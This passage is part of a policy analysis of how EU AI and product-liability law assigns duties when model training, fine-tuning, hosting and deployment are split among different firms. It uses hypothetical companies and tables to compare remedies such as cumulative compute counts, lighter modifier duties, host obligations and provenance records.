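A subsidiary with no assets can shield its parent from a clean-up bill because nobody can collect more than the subsidiary has. That bill comes after the damage, whereas most duties in AI laws apply before any damage occurs. Norrland must document its model whether it has €10 billion or €10,000, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market without collecting any money. A subsidiary with no assets therefore gives little protection against such an order, although it works fairly well against the fine for ignoring one.

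The pollution studies are more relevant to claims for compensation. If a large software company left the riskiest fine-tuning to a firm like Finch, rejected applicants could win their case but receive no compensation. Many AI failures show up sooner than an industrial disease, though, so the small firm has less time to close before claims arrive. A biased ranking is an exception because applicants rarely learn how a chatbot scored anyone else.

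Model developers also have a reason to accept responsibility that polluters lack, because they want people to know their names. Moonshot was pleased when users found Kimi inside Composer 2. EU law generally treats a company as the provider if it markets a model under its own name, so a developer that wants the credit usually gets the duties too. This is less true of firms earlier in the supply chain, such as those that supply training data or label images. They may have no public reputation to build, and their customers may prefer not to name them.

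A study of rules set in advance would be a closer comparison. Hansman, Hjort and Leon examined Peru's fishmeal industry, in which boats tend to overfish and the factories they supply pollute the air. They use a 2009 reform to show that regulating one stage of such a chain without regard to the next can cause harm. An AI law that regulates model providers but ignores dataset builders would leave a similar gap. But the boats and factories were separate because they do different jobs, so the study doesn't show companies creating such a gap to avoid duties.

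None of this research measures how companies behave near a legal threshold, which is the situation Stratum or Pell would face. If developers were dividing training runs to avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties, there might be an unusual number of models just below 10^25 operations, each with a close partner that continued the training. Developers publish too few compute figures to check for this pattern. Even if models did cluster below the threshold, someone would still have to check whether a partner had continued the training, because a company working alone can also stop early.

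## Rules that could close the gaps

Legislators can reassign a duty without proving why a company divided the work. They need to address three problems: nobody holds the duty, the entity that holds it cannot carry it out, or regulators or victims cannot reach that entity. A rule that fixes one of these problems can make another worse.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, allocates duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. When one company does everything itself, these criteria all point to that company. In the recruitment example they point to different firms, because Norrland controlled the main training run, Tallis can best foresee how recruiters will use the ranking, and Brandt benefits from it every day. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that putting the full burden on one participant makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge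 and control. A remedy therefore has to either assign the duty to a firm that has the relevant knowledge or ensure that the firm with the duty receives that knowledge.

### Adding up the whole chain

In the chain of Stratum, Alba, Brix and Corvo, Corvo's modification takes the model past the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but no modifier adds enough training compute to become a provider. A rule that counted all the training compute, no matter which company used it, would make one of them responsible for the systemic-risk duties. The Commission included such a rule in its 2025 consultation draft but left it out of the final guidelines. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, supported the draft rule because it would stop firms from avoiding these duties by splitting development among themselves.

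Which firm becomes the provider depends on what the law compares the total with. If it compares the model's cumulative compute with 10^25 operations, Corvo becomes the provider. If it instead adds up the modifications and compares them with a third of Stratum's compute, Brix becomes the provider, because Alba and Brix have together added 57 percent. If the count then restarts from Brix's version, Corvo adds only 18 percent and does not become a provider, although its version crosses the systemic-risk line. The comparison with 10^25 therefore matters most for safety. It should apply only to the firm that takes the model over the line. Otherwise, a student who fine-tuned Corvo's model for an afternoon would become the provider of a systemic-risk model.

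Most of the burden would fall on Corvo, which would have to assess a whole model after doing about 15 percent of its training. Corvo would also need to know the running total of training compute, because otherwise it could be subject to the duty without being able to tell. A law could require each modifier above a minimum size to publish the compute it added and the total it inherited, which would take little work for a firm that keeps records.

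Compute is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues on techniques for improving a finished model. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training. A modifier could therefore change a model substantially while adding little to its total training compute.

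Hacker and Holweg propose a second test, "consequence scanning", in which a firm that modifies a model assesses how the change could affect everyone concerned. If the firm finds major risks, it becomes a provider however little compute it used. Letting a model search an ordinary company archive would normally pass, while letting it search a nuclear oversight agency's files probably would not. The test would catch changes that a compute count misses. But the firm does its own scan and takes on duties if it finds major risks, which gives it a reason not to find them. A regulator would therefore need the power to request the scan and challenge it.

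### Lighter duties for modifiers

A modifier in the EU currently either becomes a provider or has almost no duties for the model. Williams and colleagues describe a possible middle category, which depends on three questions:

1. Is the original model already subject to regulation?
2. Has the modifier knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way?
3. If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or a large gain in dangerous skills?

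If the answer to the first question and at least one of the others is yes, the modifier would have two duties. First, it would have to register with an authority and state what it had changed and why. Second, it would have to show either that the change left the risk acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk. It could often meet this second duty by showing that its version stayed within the limits of the original developer's safety assessment.

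This addresses both the case where nobody holds a duty and the case where the holder cannot comply, since a firm like Finch could describe its own changes but could never document Norrland's training run. However, Williams and colleagues don't recommend introducing these duties yet. They would start with voluntary guidance and require original developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. Regulators would then watch for harm from modified models before deciding whether to regulate modifiers directly.

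If "subject to regulation" in the first question means subject to the systemic-risk duties, Stratum's model does not qualify, so the rule would not cover Alba, Brix or Corvo in the three-modifier chain. Williams and colleagues intended the condition to keep the law from spreading to models that nobody had thought worth regulating, but it also excludes models that become risky only through modification. The condition would work better if it also applied to the modified model.

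The second question also leaves a gap, because it covers only what a modifier does knowingly. Finch might weaken Norrland's refusals by accident and have no reason to suspect it. A duty to run the same standard set of questions on the model before and after fine-tuning would close most of this gap at modest cost. Hacker and Holweg propose a similar approach, in which the original developer tests the base model in general conditions and the modifier tests its version for the intended use. In their two-track scheme, substantial changes require a proportionate risk evaluation before release, while minor ones need only a consequence scan and documentation.

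Regulating only the original developer would keep the law smaller, but Williams and colleagues see a loophole. A developer barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data.

### Duties on large companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that frontier AI law should attach duties to large companies instead of to models. Such a rule would cover large companies' efficient models that fall below California's compute threshold. It would also close the subsidiary loophole if the law treated a corporate group as one company, much as California already does when it adds up affiliates' revenue.

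Independent partners are harder. Take a law that covers any group spending more than $1 billion a year on AI development. Pell Labs, whose training run cost about $194 million, would be outside it. Vantry, the large software company that resells Pell's model, might be outside it too if it trained nothing of its own. There are at least three ways to write the rule:

| What the law counts | Effect on Pell, its investor Ostrand and Vantry |
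|---|---|
| Only what a group spends on its own development | Pell's model escapes unless Pell itself is large |
| Also what a group pays others to develop | Ostrand may be covered, but can test the model only if its contract with Pell allows it |
| Every model a large group sells, whoever trained it | Vantry must assess Pell's model before selling it |

The last version seems best for this chain. Vantry has the money to commission tests and can refuse to sell the model until Pell hands over its records. Pell would bear part of the burden through a lower price or a longer negotiation. A large company also has assets and an address, so regulators are less likely to lose track of the duty holder.

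This kind of rule would miss a small company that builds something dangerous, though. At the prices used for Pell, each modifier in the Stratum chain spends about $2.5 million, and the whole chain spends about $16 million. None of the four firms would come near the threshold. Supporters could reply that a model this cheap is unlikely to be among the most capable, but cheap modifications can remove safeguards from the most capable models. A legislature worried about both would have to keep some duties on models.

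### Duties on hosting platforms

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, point out that the AI Act "barely contemplates" the cloud services and model-hosting sites through which many models now reach users. They think these sites could be pivotal in monitoring risks and passing on information. (Amazon and Microsoft, which host models themselves, were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input.)

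A host such as Modelshelf could warn users when a model turns out to be faulty. Suppose Brandt notices that the recruitment chatbot marks down foreign names and tells Tallis. Tallis traces the fault to Finch's fine-tuned model, but Finch has closed, and Tallis doesn't know who else downloaded it. If Modelshelf requires an account for downloads, it could warn all those users the same day. Norrland would have no duty to help. According to Meyers and colleagues, the Act doesn't require providers of models without systemic risk to exchange information about serious incidents with firms further down the chain.

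A host could also require uploaders to name the parent model and state the total compute used so far before publishing. Since habit seems to explain much of the missing paperwork on Hugging Face, required fields might improve records without any fines. Hacker and Holweg would go further by giving AI hosts duties like those in the EU's platform law, including some content moderation, public reporting and a way for people to flag harmful models.

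Such duties partly address all three failures. They give information to a holder who lacks it, and they give regulators a company to contact after an uploader has disappeared. But a host that passes on warnings still hasn't assessed any models, and it couldn't plausibly assess two million of them. If the law made hosts answer for every upload, they would probably delete anything doubtful, including models for security research, and small hosts might close.

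Uploaders could also move to a site in another country, which limits what rules for hosts can achieve. The copies of models with weakened safeguards show this limit, but three accounts had made about half of them. A host can therefore do some good by acting on a few heavily used accounts, even if determined users go elsewhere. A sensible minimum is for all hosts to collect basic facts, pass on warnings and respond to notices, and for only the largest sites to have more expensive duties.

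### Records that travel with the data and model

A record of origin could list a model's parent, the datasets used at each stage, the compute added and the tests already done. It could also include a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, so that Tallis could check that its copy of Finch's model was the one Finch had described. A matching fingerprint proves that two files are identical, but not that Finch told the truth about how it made the model.

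Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original models as well as the paperwork. Developers could voluntarily deposit an unmodified version in a reference repository, and a second voluntary registry would record the main features of modified versions. When something went wrong, an investigator could give the original and modified models the same prompts. If only Finch's version marked down foreign names, the fault would lie in Finch's changes.

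Storage would be affordable. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 140 gigabytes, so all four versions in the Stratum chain would fit on an ordinary disk. Hacker and Holweg say training data are too large and sensitive to deposit. At best, the deposit could list the sources of Textgrove's web pages, some of which will have changed or vanished by the time anybody checks.

Dishonest developers might leave a voluntary record blank, so Hacker and Holweg propose a legal presumption, which would need new legislation. If the original developer had deposited no reference model, a court in a civil case would presume that the fault came from that developer. The developer could rebut this with documents, or by showing the model to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. The second option matters for closed models because a public repository of the most capable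 ones would attract thieves.

Records mainly help a company that has a duty but cannot comply without them. Tallis could use them in its technical file, and Corvo could use them to work out the total that shows it has a duty. Keeping records from the first day is much easier than reconstructing five years of work, so a new law should probably begin with new models.

### The EU's new product liability rules

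Liability rules, by contrast, apply only after someone has suffered damage. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage from defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

According to recital 13, in the copy on Lexaris, software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information and "mere source code" are not products. The recital doesn't mention a model's parameters on their own, though Hacker and Holweg read the directive as covering models. Whether parameters alone count as a product matters less once a firm builds the model into a product, since a "component" can be any intangible item. Textgrove's collection of web pages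 looks more like information, so Textgrove would probably not be liable.

| Participant | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Maker of the finished product | Liable, including for a defective component that it built in or allowed |
| Maker of that component | Also liable if the component made the product defective |
| Firm that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it | Counts as a manufacturer, but not liable for a defect in a part the change did not affect |
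| Importer or EU representative of a foreign maker | Liable as well as the maker |
| Distributor | Liable if no responsible business in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request |
| Developer of free and open-source software outside any commercial activity | Outside the directive |

The rule for distributors also covers some online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders. A site like Modelshelf, which offers free downloads to developers, would probably not qualify.

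When several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the firm that pays can seek a share from the others. No contract can reduce the victim's claim, but Tallis can agree not to recover money from Finch if Finch was a small enterprise when it released its model.

The directive has no compute threshold for modification. A change is substantial if it meets the test in the relevant product safety law. Where that law has no test, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker had not foreseen, and also create or increase a hazard. Hacker and Holweg want the directive's rule to match the AI Act's exactly, so that a modifier becomes a manufacturer whenever it becomes a provider. If courts used the one-third indicator to decide whether a change is substantial, most fine-tuning would not qualify. But a firm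 is also a manufacturer if it develops a product or puts its own name on it. Finch would probably be liable on that ground if it supplied its model commercially.

The defence for unaffected parts will be awkward to apply to AI models, because fine-tuning often changes parameters throughout a model, unlike replacing a car's brakes, which leaves the steering untouched. A practical substitute is to compare the modified model with the original. Hacker and Holweg would hold the modifier responsible if the original does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the original developer if it does, and both if both contributed.

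The directive's main limitation is the kind of damage it covers. A person can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used for professional purposes. An applicant whom the recruitment chatbot rejected because of a foreign name has suffered none of these. Hacker and Holweg note that EU discrimination law imposes strict liability but has no explicit rules on who in an AI supply chain is liable. They think the original developer should be liable only if its unmodified model discriminates in much the same way.

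For other kinds of harm, victims must rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove that somebody was at fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist and Green groups in the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed them. One Green member wants the rules to cover testing and development too, which would include incidents like the one at Hugging Face. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain.

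### Which countries have adopted the directive

Each member state must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

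Germany's Bundestag has since passed the law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the week of 8 October, the date announced for the vote in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026). The German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's public consultation ended on 12 November, but that the government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Reed Smith had listed Slovakia and the Netherlands as close to adoption, so more than four countries may have been on time.

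The delays matter to victims because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. A person injured in a country that hasn't implemented the directive on time must generally sue under the old national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Some differences will remain even after every country has implemented it. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland will continue to exclude that defence.

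### A free model in a paid app

Suppose Marle University publishes a language model for free, as part of its research and outside any commercial activity. In January 2027, Tallis builds the model into a new app that checks recipes for allergens and sells it for €5 a month. Ilona, a customer in Hungary with a sesame allergy, asks about a sauce. The model wrongly treats tahini, a sesame paste, as safe. She spends two nights in hospital and loses €3,000 in pay.

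Ilona can sue Tallis, but she has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury. That is fairly easy here because the app failed at its one purpose. In a less obvious case, she could ask the court to order Tallis to disclose evidence, and the court would presume a defect if Tallis refused. Tallis only has to disclose evidence it has, which doesn't include Marle's training records. But the court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Ilona shows that a defect is likely.

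Tallis cannot defend itself by blaming Marle's model, because it chose to build the model into its app. It also can't rely on having known little about the training, because the scientific-knowledge defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, and a few dozen questions about sesame would have exposed this fault. Tallis has to pay, and it can't recover the money from Marle under the directive, which doesn't cover Marle's free software.

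If Tallis had used Norrland's model instead, the answer would depend on whether Norrland supplied it commercially. If it did, Ilona could claim the full amount from either company. Free software can still be commercial. Supplying it in return for personal data can count, according to a chart from IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. If the fault came from a version that Finch had fine-tuned, and Finch had since closed, Ilona could still recover everything from Tallis. She would be left with nothing only if every liable firm had failed. Member states may set up compensation schemes for that situation, but they don't have to.

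If Tallis had trained the model itself, Ilona would have had the same claim against the same company. For the injuries it covers, the directive therefore largely removes the effect of splitting development, except that some of the evidence stayed with Marle. But Tallis, which may be the smallest business in the chain, has to pay for a fault it didn't introduce. It could buy insurance, test more carefully, or switch from university models to a large supplier that promises to cover such claims. Switching would be safer for Tallis but worse for competition.

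### The three-modifier chain under each rule

Applied to the Stratum chain, the remedies have very different effects.

| Rule | Who has a duty concerning Corvo's version? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up compute along the chain | Corvo, with the full systemic-risk duties | Corvo may not know the earlier figures |
| Lighter duties for modifiers | Possibly Corvo, but nobody if the law looks only at whether Stratum's model was a systemic-risk one | Modifiers may not notice the risk they add |
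| Duties on large companies | Nobody, if all four firms and their customers are small | The model goes unassessed |
| Duties on hosts | The hosting site, which asks for the compute total and passes on warnings | Nobody has to test the model before release |
| Records of origin | Each firm, for its own entry | The record shows that the model crossed the threshold, but nobody has to act on it |
| Product liability | Corvo and any earlier firm whose work caused the defect, if they supplied the model commercially; also the maker of a product containing it | Nothing happens until someone is injured |

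Only the first rule would reliably make somebody assess Corvo's model before release, and Corvo would need Alba's and Brix's figures to follow it. Alba and Brix could publish the figures or share them under written agreements, but firms that download public models often have nobody to sign an agreement with.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

New duties would affect many firms that have done no harm. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023, according to Williams and colleagues. If registration took each of 18,000 firms three working days, the total would be about 245 working years. Some firms would leave the market, and others would ignore the law, expecting not to be caught. Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more customers, so a rule meant to control powerful developers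 could strengthen their position.

Universities could more simply avoid the rules by no longer publishing their models. Marle earns nothing from its model and gains little from keeping a compliance file for strangers. Companies with open models might also stop releasing them if the law held them responsible for later modifications, which they can do little to control. Small firms would then lose a cheap starting point, and outsiders would find it harder to test the models.

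There is also little proof that separation itself has caused harm. Researchers have measured lost refusals and missing licences, but hardly anyone has traced an injury to a model's transfer from one firm to another. Such injuries may be rare, or they may be impossible to trace because so few models on Hugging Face name even their training data. The second possibility is a stronger argument for better records than for new safety duties, because records would help show which explanation is right.

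Stanciuc reports that Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led the European Parliament's work on the amendments to the AI Act, argues the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Waiting for those parts to take effect is reasonable for recruitment tools, since the high-risk rules begin only in December 2027 and may well prompt suppliers to share more. Waiting would do less for Textgrove or Corvo, because the existing rules don't cover them and still won't when the whole Act applies.

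Meyers and colleagues take a position between these. They propose that legislators set general principles for cooperation instead of prescribing every role, because fixed roles soon become outdated. They also argue that the law should not favour one way of organising the work over another without a good reason, such as accountability. A single company that trained Corvo's model would have to add up all the compute it used. Asking independent firms to pass on a running total is a small step towards treating both arrangements alike, and it takes far less work than making each firm repeat the safety assessment.
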